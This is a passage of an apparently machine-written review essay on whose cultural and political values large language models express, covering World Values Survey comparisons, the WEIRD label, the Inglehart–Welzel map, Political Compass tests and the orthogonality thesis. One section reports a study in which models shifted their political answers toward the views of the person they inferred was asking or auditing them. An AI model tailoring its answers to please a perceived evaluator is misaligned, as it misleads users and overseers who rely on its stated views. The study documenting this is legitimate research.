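# Whose Values Do Larger Language Models Express? Cultural and Political Skew, and Whether It Counts as Moral Improvement

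## The claim that capable models have better values, and the question of whose

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask these models about right and wrong, and the answers favour some positions over others. To find out which, researchers give the models questions from opinion surveys and compare their answers with those of people in many countries.

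One such question is whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) put this World Values Survey question to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The model chose "never justified". New Zealand was the closest match of any country, with 91% of respondents giving that answer, and Tajikistan was the most distant, with 23%.

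So the model's reply is much closer to the answers of some populations than to those of others. Most readers will also think the reply is right. Neither observation supports the other, because a model could match New Zealanders on a question they get wrong, and the fact that New Zealanders give a correct answer is no reason to doubt it.

The gap between 91% and 23% is also easy to misread. Respondents chose a point on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), so the "never" group excludes people who chose 2 as well as people who chose 9. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) publishes the raw counts in its online catalogue, and its *World Values Survey* (2024) entry for Tajikistan shows that half of the sample chose 2. The table compares those counts with IHSN's figures for Pakistan and with those for Czechia in its *World Values Survey* (2023) entry.

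| Point on the scale | Tajikistan, 2020 | Pakistan, 2018 | Czechia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never justifiable) | 22.7% | 71.0% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 49.8% | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| 1 to 3 together | 87.5% | 83.3% | 82.9% |

On the lowest point alone, Tajikistan looks far from the other samples, and Pakistan has a higher share than Czechia, an EU member. On the three lowest points together, the samples lie within five percentage points of one another, and Tajikistan has the highest share. IHSN warns that these are counts of cases, not population estimates, so small differences mean little. Perhaps half of the Tajik respondents had some rare exception in mind or were reluctant to use the very end of the scale. Either way, people outside the West also answer "never".

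### The World Values Survey and the term WEIRD

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his team started the World Values Survey in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study, and its national teams have since worked in more than 120 societies. About every five years, they give a standard questionnaire on religion, family, politics, ethics and related subjects to representative samples of adults. For the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, the guidelines called for an effective sample of at least 1,200 people per country, or 1,000 where the population was under two million. Each team had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. According to the World Values Survey, an eighth wave began in January 2024.

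Most of the seventh-wave interviews took place face to face, but Australian and Dutch respondents, among others, filled in the form themselves. People may answer a question about domestic violence differently in front of an interviewer, so some of the difference between countries could come from the survey method.

Researchers often combine these data with the European ones. The joint file for 2017 to 2022 holds answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The longer merged series, which goes back to 1981, is called the Integrated Values Surveys. It is the source for the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes of values.

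Psychologists call the populations that answered most like GPT-3.5 WEIRD, meaning Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) coined the term in *The weirdest people in the world?*, which criticized psychologists for generalizing about "people" from narrow samples. In a survey of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. The paper compared results across societies on visual illusions, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and other matters, and concluded that WEIRD subjects were often outliers.

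Later uses of the label "WEIRD" tend to leave out two points from that paper. Henrich and colleagues excluded personal values from their review because researchers already expected those to vary between societies. They also took no position on what caused the differences they found, though they thought many were probably cultural and others could reflect people's surroundings or genes. The label originally described samples of people, but the literature on language models now applies it to opinions, as when Zhou and colleagues write of "WEIRD values". There it refers to the views common in a group of countries rather than to a doctrine. The group is not entirely Western, since Japan was among the countries whose answers on wife-beating came close to the model's.

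### Capability, better values and the orthogonality thesis

GPT-3.5's successors are far more capable, and some observers think their moral judgment has improved too. Cosmos Institute's essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes current systems as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". Others take the improvement for granted. In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026), the psychologist Jim Everett and his co-authors describe an "unspoken assumption" that a better-performing system will also be more moral.

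A version of the claim that researchers can measure comes from Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. The Moral Machine is a set of life-and-death dilemmas, originally about self-driving cars, in which a respondent must choose who is to be spared. Takemoto compared the choices of models of very different sizes with those of human respondents and proposed a regular law of improvement with size. Here improvement means a shorter distance from human preferences. That definition invites the question that Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) took as the title of a paper, *Which Humans?*

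Phrases such as "a more capable model" cover several things that can come apart, and the terms need fixing.

- *Pretraining* is the stage in which developers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well across a vast collection of writing.
- A *base model* is the result of pretraining alone. It continues text and does not reliably behave as an assistant.
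- *Post-training* makes an assistant of it. Developers first train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then optimize it towards the answers that people, or other models standing in for them, prefer.
- *Scale* is the size of a model and of what went into it: parameters, data and computing power.
- *Capability* is how well a model performs on tests of knowledge, reasoning and skill. It usually rises with scale, but a small recent model can outperform a large old one.
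- *Expressed values* are the moral and political positions a model takes in its answers. The term carries no claim about whether the model holds anything inwardly.

The idea that capability improves values seems to conflict with the *orthogonality thesis*. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard form, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An artificial agent could be highly intelligent in that sense and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom allowed some weak constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid, and could modify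 itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

The natural objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see what is right and want to do it. Bostrom first cites David Hume's view that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis does not depend on Hume, because some other desire, if strong enough, could override whatever pull moral beliefs have. And even if there are objective moral facts that nobody can fully grasp without acting on them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty for grasping them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

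All of this concerns which agents are possible. Bostrom did not predict that the systems people build will have randomly scattered goals, and he noted that competent designers could make an agent's goals predictable. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that extremely intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical systems. No number of well-behaved models can refute a claim of that kind, just as a long list of kind geniuses would not show that cruel ones are impossible. Such models can be evidence about the empirical claim, which people often confuse with the claim about possibility, that more capability does not by itself improve values in the systems companies build.

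The most direct attack along these lines comes from a weak source, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with the help of language models. The post, *value alignment without moral training preliminary evidence*, proposes that capable reasoners who know enough about beings with interests tend to reach ethical conclusions even if nobody trained them to. Bostrom's thesis would then hold for a system with a fixed goal but might fail for one that reasons openly about a situation. All the models the author tested had gone through post-training, and the author concedes that their moral verdicts may come from it. The author says a proper test would compare a base model before and after post-training.

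Even a cleaner experiment on base models would leave a further difficulty. A rising score on a moral test is evidence that capability improves values only if it reflects more than agreement with a reference group. More capable models are better at learning what their training text contains and what their trainers reward. If the test counts one population's answers as right, and the text and trainers come largely from that population, scores will rise with capability whether or not the population is right. Suppose developers in a society where most people think a man may sometimes beat his wife trained a series of increasingly capable models on that society's writing and preferences. If the later models settled more firmly on "sometimes", greater capability would be bringing them closer to the culture's views. If they moved to "never", against both the text and the rewards, their reasoning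 would be contributing something beyond their training, and the case against the empirical reading of orthogonality would be much stronger. In the ordinary situation, where the reference group's view is also the one likely to be true, learning the culture and reasoning better would produce the same result.

### Three ways a value can be particular

The thought experiment relies on a loose phrase, "the culture". A value can belong to one culture because people there hold it, because it originated there, or because its justification depends on that culture.

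A value is particular in its holders if only members of one culture accept it. It is particular in its origin if it arose in one culture, even if it has since spread. It is particular in its justification if the only good reasons for it depend on assumptions that outsiders have no reason to share. Algebra is not a value, but it shows that something can be particular in its origin without being particular in the other two ways. It takes its name from a book that al-Khwarizmi wrote in ninth-century Baghdad, but schools everywhere teach it, and its proofs don't depend on any premise peculiar to Baghdad.

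The abolition of slavery is the harder and more useful example, because opinion about it changed over time. In the 1780s the organized campaign against the Atlantic slave trade was largely the work of Quakers and other Protestants in Britain and North America, together with formerly enslaved Africans such as Olaudah Equiano. Most people in the world had never heard of it, and a survey would have shown a minority opinion concentrated in particular places and religious groups. Today no country's law recognizes property in human beings, and hardly anyone defends it in public. A view that began with a small group is now held by nearly everyone. Many of the early campaigners argued from Scripture, but they also argued from what slavery did to the enslaved, and that argument doesn't depend on Quaker theology.

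A widely accepted value can also rest on a justification that only some people accept. Well over a billion Jews and Muslims, living in nearly every country, hold that eating pork is forbidden. The usual reason is a divine command, which is not a reason for people who do not accept the scriptures containing it.

On these distinctions, the 91% and 23% figures are evidence about who holds the view, and the figures for Pakistan and Czechia show that many people outside the West answer "never". The survey does not record where respondents got their view, and Henrich and colleagues' caution about the sources of population differences applies here too. The case against beating one's wife can be justified by the harm to her and by the fact that she has not agreed to it, and neither consideration is exclusive to one culture. A critic could answer that "never" also requires the premise that a husband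 has no authority to punish, which some traditions have denied. A larger survey would not settle this disagreement, because it is about reasons.

Arguments about the values of language models often use evidence of one kind to support a conclusion of another. Someone who shows that a model answers like New Zealanders may conclude that its morality is merely Western, but a view held by Westerners can have reasons behind it that aren't specifically Western. Someone else may notice the same resemblance, judge the shared answer to be good, and credit the model with moral insight, but a model that merely copied New Zealanders would have given the same answer.

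## Nearness to a population: how far models answer like Western survey respondents

To claim that a model answers like New Zealanders, a researcher has to measure how similar their answers are. One question isn't enough, as the Tajik answers on wife-beating showed, so researchers ask dozens or hundreds and score how closely the model's answers match each country's.

### Scoring a model against a country

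A single reply from a model is a poor match for a national sample, because people in the sample disagree. So researchers collect a spread of answers, either by asking the model the same question many times with some randomness or by reading off the probability it assigns to each answer option. They can then compare the resulting percentages with those for each country.

A common score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. For a model's answers *P* and a country's answers *Q*, it is

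$$\text{similarity}(P,Q) = 1 - \sqrt{H\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}}$$

*H* is entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the answer options, which measures how divided a group is. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when a group splits evenly between two options. The formula compares the entropy of a pool made up half of the model's answers and half of the country's with the average entropy of the two halves. The similarity is 1 if both distribute their answers the same way, because pooling then adds no entropy, and 0 if they never give the same answer.

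The World Values Survey asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. Suppose a model chooses "can be trusted" in 90 of 100 runs, compared with 80% of people in country A and 40% in country B. The entropy is 0.469 for the model and 0.722 for country A, an average of 0.595. Pooling the two sets of answers with equal weight gives a split of 85% to 15%, which has an entropy of 0.610. The difference is 0.014, its square root is 0.12, and the similarity to country A is one minus that, or 0.88. For country B, the pooled split is 65% to 35%, the difference is 0.214, and the similarity is 0.54. Averaging the similarities over all the questions gives one score per country.

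This score ignores the order of the options. If a model always chooses 1 on a ten-point scale and everyone in a country chooses 2, the similarity is 0, just as it would be if everyone there had chosen 10. Tajikistan, where many people chose 2 on wife-beating, therefore looks distant from a model that answers 1. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, explain the usual remedy, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale a country's answers would have to move to match the model's. Dividing that distance by the longest possible move and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.89 for the country where everyone chose 2.

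Other studies correlate a model's average answer to each question with a country's. Correlation shows whether the two rate the same things high and low, but not how far apart their answers are. A model whose answers were all two points above a country's would still correlate perfectly with it.

For their best-known result, Atari and colleagues put the questions of the survey's seventh wave to an OpenAI GPT model, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared 262 variables with the replies of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They correlated the model's answers with each nation's averages, then compared these correlations with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, which covered 49 of the nations. The correlation between the two was −.70, so the further a nation's culture was from American culture, the less the model answered like its people. Similarity to the model was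 even more strongly related to wealth and development, with correlations of .85 for both income per head and the United Nations' Human Development Index.

The −.70 comes from the survey answers, although the paper's abstract attributes it to "cognitive psychological tasks". In a separate cognitive task, the model chose which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belong together. People in WEIRD countries more often pair by category (hair and beard), and others more often by use (hair and shampoo). The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

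In the same year, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls, and scored one model on it with the Jensen–Shannon formula. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which reviews the field, reports that the model's answers to English questions were closest to those of people in "the USA, Canada, Australia, and several European and South American countries". The Anthropic study and the one described before it used different scores and models but arrived at similar lists.

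### The cultural map

Many researchers use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map to see which values models share with a population, since an average over hundreds of questions does not show this. The map's two axes are based on only ten questions.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists answers that mark each end of the two axes. At the survival end, people put security before self-expression, describe themselves as not very happy, think homosexuality is never justifiable, would not sign a petition and are wary of trusting others. At the traditional end, they say God is very important in their lives, want children to learn obedience and faith more than independence, and think abortion is never justifiable. The other two questions, on national pride and respect for authority, also belong to the traditional versus secular-rational axis. The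 opposite answers mark the self-expression and secular-rational ends. Some writers call the self-expression end "liberal", meaning these attitudes rather than left-wing party politics.

The axes come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ten answers on which people differ most. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining differences as possible. A final rotation adjusts the two sums so that each question counts mainly towards one of them.

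Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024). They first rebuilt the map from surveys of people conducted between 2005 and 2022, averaging individual positions to get a point for each of 107 countries and territories. The two axes accounted for 39% of the variation in people's answers. They then asked each model the ten questions in English, telling it to answer as "an average human being" and using ten variants of that phrase. They had only one phrasing for GPT-3 because OpenAI withdrew the model. They converted the replies to the human scale, applied the weights from the human data, and averaged the resulting points, so the models' answers did not affect the axes.

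On this map, likeness is the straight-line distance between a model and a country. The table gives the distances for four of the models.

| Model | Nearest country | Farthest country | Average over all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden, 0.24 | Jordan, 5.14 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia, 0.86 | Jordan, 4.19 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands, 0.21 | Jordan, 4.34 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland, 0.20 | Jordan, 4.10 | 2.42 |

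All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on the other axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were on the secular side and GPT-4 was near the global average. GPT-4o is close to Finland on the map because its ten answers add up to almost the same two totals as the Finnish average. Different sets of answers can produce the same totals, so GPT-4o may still disagree with Finns on individual questions.

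The result has held for a wider range of developers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four built in China, all fell in the self-expression half, although changing only the prompt's tone could move a model by as much as 2.4 units. The title of *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) suggests the same pattern. *The Economist* has since run 25 frontier models through the survey. The investor Tunguz (2026), who reproduces its chart, notes that most are in the self-expression half, but that the models are far apart from one another.

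### More languages, and advice in place of questionnaires

The studies of the map used ten questions in English. *LLMs and Cultural Values* put 63 questions in 11 languages to ten models from the United States, Europe and China. The World Values Survey supplied 39 of the questions, and the other 24 came from the Values Survey Module of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which grew out of a survey of employees at an international company. Native speakers checked the translations. Each language stood for one country, such as Hindi for India or Dutch for the Netherlands. Arabic stood for Egypt or, in Hofstede's data, for the Arab countries together. The study ran several versions of each prompt repeatedly, collected 332,640 responses and correlated them with the national averages.

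The models' answers were closest to those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whichever country the model came from. The study included only seven other countries (Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Russia and Turkey), so the comparison had no Nordic country and only one English-speaking one. The models' answers were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive only on some, such as social tolerance. Their overall similarity to the Netherlands can therefore depend heavily on a few subjects.

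People ask chatbots for advice but rarely ask them to fill in questionnaires. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, among them an arranged marriage, a clash between a career and parents' wishes, and whether to challenge a manager. The prompts presented users from ten countries, in English or the local language, with or without a sentence naming the country. This produced 840 pieces of advice.

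Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then rated each piece of advice from 1 (putting the family or group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). The audit averaged the two ratings and subtracted the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same five-point scale. For example, a rating of 3.9 for advice to an Indian user about a woman's career after marriage, against a survey average of 2.08, gives a gap of +1.82.

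The advice was more individualist than local opinion, with an average gap of +0.76. The gap was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and +0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the countries singled out in the results, Nigeria had the largest gap (+1.85), while India had +0.82 and Germany +0.68. Advice to Japanese users was less individualist than local opinion (−0.43). By topic, the gap was largest on women's careers after marriage (+1.85) and arranged marriage (+1.78), while the models were slightly more deferential than local opinion about challenging a manager (−0.26).

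The direction of these results agrees with the surveys, but there are several reasons to doubt the sizes of the gaps. The two judges' ratings correlated at only .575, so they shared about a third of their variation. If the judges have the same lean as the models they rated, they may rate advice centred on the individual's wishes as neutral, which would make the gaps look smaller than they are. Subtracting an opinion average from a rating of advice also assumes that a 3 means the same on both scales. Some of the audit's survey references also look wrong. It labels question 45 of the seventh wave as a question about divorce, but that question asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. It places obedience at question 31, but the questions on what children should learn are numbers 7 to 17. If the local figures came from the numbered questions, some gaps measure something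 other than what their labels suggest. The figure for Japan, which made Japan more individualist than the United States, most needs checking.

### Near a population, or outside all of them

Some country will always be nearest to a model, whatever the model's answers. So when Finland or the United States ranks first, the model may answer much as people there do, or it may answer unlike any population and only be closer to that country than to the others.

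GPT-4o's position on the map supports the first description, because it was within about 0.2 units of both Finland and Andorra. GPT-4 was more isolated, with no country closer than 0.86 units. But the map omits 61% of the variation, and a model that is close to a country on the map's two axes may differ from it on the rest. Atari and colleagues examined more than two components of their own, much larger set of questions. The GPT model was close to WEIRD countries on the first two components but an outlier from every population on the third and fourth. They concluded that the model is an outlier whose closest neighbours are WEIRD populations.

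Some models appear to fall outside the range of countries on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad's chart stops at 2.6 on the secular axis, and the only points they report beyond that are two small Chinese models, Qwen2.5-1.5B at 3.77 and Qwen2.5-3B at 3.96. On the self-expression axis, GPT-4o-mini reached 6.05, while the next-highest models were at 3.66. Calling any of these positions "Western" describes their direction from the centre of the map, and no Western country is located there.

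Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, found the same pattern in a leading commercial model on a longer list of questions. He compared Claude Sonnet with 90 nations on 55 World Values Survey questions, which he chose because countries differ on them. Claude's overall profile was closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries, but on most of the questions its answers were more extreme than the human averages, which Pourdavood calls "beyond-human extremity".

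This is partly arithmetic. Suppose that 70% of a country's people choose 10 on the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable and 30% choose 1. The national average is 7.3. A model that always chooses 10 agrees with most people in that country but is well above its average, and it would be above any country's average unless everybody there chose 10. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini gave 10 on this question every time. So a model can be an outlier because it always gives the same answer to a question that divides every country, even if some people in those countries give that answer too.

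*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses with different value orientations, and gave models the same prompts. People's preferences varied widely within all five countries, while the models' English responses were almost entirely secular and oriented toward self-expression. In Hindi, some models switched to traditional and survival-oriented responses. These models may be closer to a group of like-minded people spread across many countries than to the average of any one country. Country rankings can't test this because they treat each country as a single point.

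### What "Western" hides

The countries nearest to the models vary between analyses. Atari and colleagues found that the United States and Uruguay were nearest. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared seven models with 64 countries and found the closest match with the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and the poorest with Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. On the cultural map, the nearest were mostly the Nordic countries or the Netherlands. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the United States lies closer to the survival side of the map than Australia and the Nordic countries do, which makes it a less obvious match there. A model can therefore be closest to Americans on the whole questionnaire and closest to Finns on ten of its questions.

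Japan fits the "Western" label worst. Zhou and colleagues class Japan, South Korea, Chile and Argentina as countries that meet the WEIRD criteria without being Western. Japan's answers were among the closest to the models' on the wife-beating question and again on the 63 questions in 11 languages. In that second study, the four nearest countries are also the four richest of the eleven, and income explains the list better than being Western does. Survey researchers have also often described a Japanese habit of choosing the middle of a scale, and the models' fairly neutral answers may happen to match it.

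Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), tested the role of income directly. They used the Wasserstein distance to compare GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 World Values Survey questions with those of 64 countries. They also gave each country a separate value for each WEIRD trait, such as a yes or no for Western and average years of schooling for Educated. Each trait on its own correlated with greater similarity to the model. When they entered all five together, only Rich and Western still predicted similarity reliably, and Rich had the larger standardized effect (0.47 against 0.32). The model represented East Asian countries and Russia fairly well, at least when the prompt specified the country.

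This result comes from one older model, and wealth is correlated with many other things, including how many people write on the internet and how freely. Qi and colleagues found that a rating of internet freedom accounted for part of the effect of income but not all of it. Researchers often choose East Asia for the "non-WEIRD" side of a study because its respondents are easy to reach. A study that adds Japan or South Korea to a Western sample may be adding another rich population that the models already match, and it will still leave out the people they match worst, in countries such as Ethiopia and Bangladesh.

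## Political leaning: liberal in which sense, and compared with whom

Much of the disagreement within a country follows party lines, so researchers also ask where a model would stand in a country's politics. They usually ask about the United States, and they usually find that the model is "liberal". In this literature, that word can mean committed to individual rights and autonomy, on the left of a country's party politics, or at the self-expression end of the cultural map.

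A model can be liberal in one sense and not in another. Suppose a model opposes laws against Holocaust denial wherever they exist. Its commitment to free expression is the same in every country. In the United States, its answer agrees with constitutional law and does not separate Democrats from Republicans. In Germany, where Holocaust denial is a crime and the established parties support the ban, the same answer is outside the mainstream. If the model also favours tax-funded health care, that puts it on the left in the United States but not in Britain, where Conservative governments have also run a tax-funded health service.

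The cultural map measures something different. Three of the five questions on its survival versus self-expression axis concern happiness, trust in others and signing petitions. A petition against abortion counts as much as one in favour of it, so a conservative who is happy, trusts others and signs petitions scores towards the self-expression end on all three. A fourth question, on acceptance of homosexuality, divides left from right in some countries but hardly at all in others. In Sweden, for example, the centre-right Moderates joined the Social Democrats in voting for same-sex marriage in 2009.

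### The Americans that early models resembled

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study, compared language models only with Americans. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys to compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 demographic groups, and measured how closely they matched using the Wasserstein distance.

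The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, high-income, well-educated and non-religious people. Respondents chose the label "liberal" themselves, so it has its American party-political meaning here. People aged 65 and over and widowed people were among the groups the models matched worst. Models that resembled liberals overall gave more conservative answers on religion.

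No one uses these models any more, and the study's design did not allow a comparison with people outside the United States. Even the American group closest to the models was not especially close. Santurkar and colleagues found that the typical gap between a model and the American public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

### Political questionnaires

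Many later studies give models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz public since 2001. It has 62 propositions, such as the claim that economic globalization should serve humanity rather than transnational corporations, and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers produce two coordinates, one running from economic left to right and the other from socially libertarian to authoritarian. The quiz therefore separates economic views from social ones, which a single left-right score would merge, but its social axis still mixes views on state power with views on sex and religion.

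Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, gave the quiz to eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and allowed them only to agree or disagree. On a scale from −1 (fully left or libertarian) to +1 (fully right or authoritarian), all eight scored left on the economy, between −0.57 and −0.92. All were also libertarian on social questions, but with a wider range, from −0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to −0.81 for Llama 3.3.

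The quiz itself is a weak instrument. Its makers do not publish the scoring, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 sets of random answers to the website and worked out the weights from the coordinates it returned. Only 18 propositions count towards the economic axis, while 43 count towards the social axis and one counts towards neither. Each economic proposition carries more weight to compensate. Changing one economic answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points on a scale from −10 to +10, so five such changes in the same direction would move a model more than five points.

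Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, add that nobody has documented how the quiz's propositions were tested, and that some are loaded and others irrelevant, such as one about astrology. The researchers built an alternative from World Values Survey questions and gave both sets, 89 statements in all, to 11 models. Each statement appeared in three versions: the original, a rewording and a reversal that expressed the opposite political view. They introduced each version in ten ways, making 30 prompts per statement. The models answered mostly in free text, which a trained classifier labelled as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

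For each political side, the score is the share of answers agreeing with that side's statements minus the share disagreeing. The total is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Its two scores are +0.4 and −0.2, and its total is −0.3, a moderate lean to the left. A model that agrees with 90% of the statements on each side and disagrees with the other 10% scores +0.8 on both, so its total is zero. Language models tend to agree with whatever they read, and this scoring cancels out agreement that is equal on both sides.

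On this measure no model was clearly on the right. GPT-4 was close to the centre, and the models that leaned furthest were only about halfway to the left-libertarian corner. GPT-3.5 showed a larger lean on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey questions, and the test also exaggerated the cultural lean of several smaller models. In an example from Faulborn and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse work should not expect society's support and that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. They call these opposite responses, but many voters hold both views, so the example is better evidence that the choice of statement matters than that the model was inconsistent.

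Other methods also find a lean to the left. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that the researcher David Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 models and found most of them left of centre. It also reports that the testing company Promptfoo tried 2,500 statements on leading models in 2025 and found all of them left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that when Röttger and colleagues asked models to write about debated issues instead of answering a quiz, the texts were closer to the positions of Democrats than of Republicans. The evidence that models lean left is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how far they lean.

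### The language of the question

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 phrasings of each prompt. Answers in English were among the most left-libertarian, especially from the larger models. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian did not follow the pattern. The smaller version of Aya Expanse, Cohere's multilingual model, scored in the authoritarian-right quadrant in Turkish.

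Missing answers may explain some of this variation. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer to more than a quarter of the Russian questions, and many Persian answers were also missing. But the Aya models answered nearly every question in Turkish, so the Turkish result needs another explanation.

Löhr and colleagues saw similar movement in commercial models. When they asked the questions in Czech, GPT-4.1 mini moved right by 0.49 on the economic axis and towards authoritarianism by 0.57 on the social one. Adding those shifts to its English scores still leaves it slightly left and libertarian.

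Researchers disagree about what the language effect means. Gurgurov and colleagues found statistically significant differences between languages in every model and concluded that they reflect real ideological variation. Debevc and colleagues also tested 14 languages, but they varied the instructions, answer format and order of options too, in 300 combinations. They concluded that the coordinates drift with the language and that the models do not reason from a different culture in each one. A significance test alone cannot show which reading is right, because a consistent quirk of translation would also produce a reliable difference. If Turkish prompts drew out Turkish opinion, the answers should match those of Turkish survey respondents on individual questions, but neither study made this comparison.

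### The person asking and the people judging

Models' answers also vary with who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,540 Pew questions. All six were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

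Törnberg and Schimmel then put one sentence before each of 500 of the most partisan questions: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the sentence mentioned a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%. They also asked the models who the unidentified asker was likely to be, and 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. On the most partisan questions, the models predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

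Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard test partly measures how a model adapts to the person it assumes is testing it. But a model could read their sentence as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican would, so some of the shift may come from following instructions rather than from flattery. Either way, someone who gives no hint of their politics gets answers that lean left, and a Republican who mentions being one may get quite different answers.

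Ordinary users notice the lean too. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were slanted towards Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Stanford GSB, the business school where one of the researchers, Andrew Hall, works, reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. People perceived less slant when a model was instructed to be neutral.

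These ratings have an advantage over a quiz because people judged the kind of answer that users receive. However, they measure perception, specifically that of Americans. Democrats and Republicans both perceived a slant, so it is unlikely to be just a product of the raters' own partisanship.

The evidence is mixed on whether every developer's models lean left. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites studies that place xAI's Grok among the left-leaning majority, and another that found it was the only one of eight models to lean right.

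### Whether the lean reflects the facts

Defenders of the models sometimes argue that the models lean left because left-wing claims are more often true. This argument has some force on particular questions. A model that attributes recent global warming to human activity is reporting a scientific finding, and a partisan test would score the answer as left-wing. But the argument needs to explain the whole lean, including the models' answers about what governments ought to do.

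Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Reward models score text, and developers use them in post-training to push a language model towards text that scores highly, so a political lean in the reward model can pass into the assistant.

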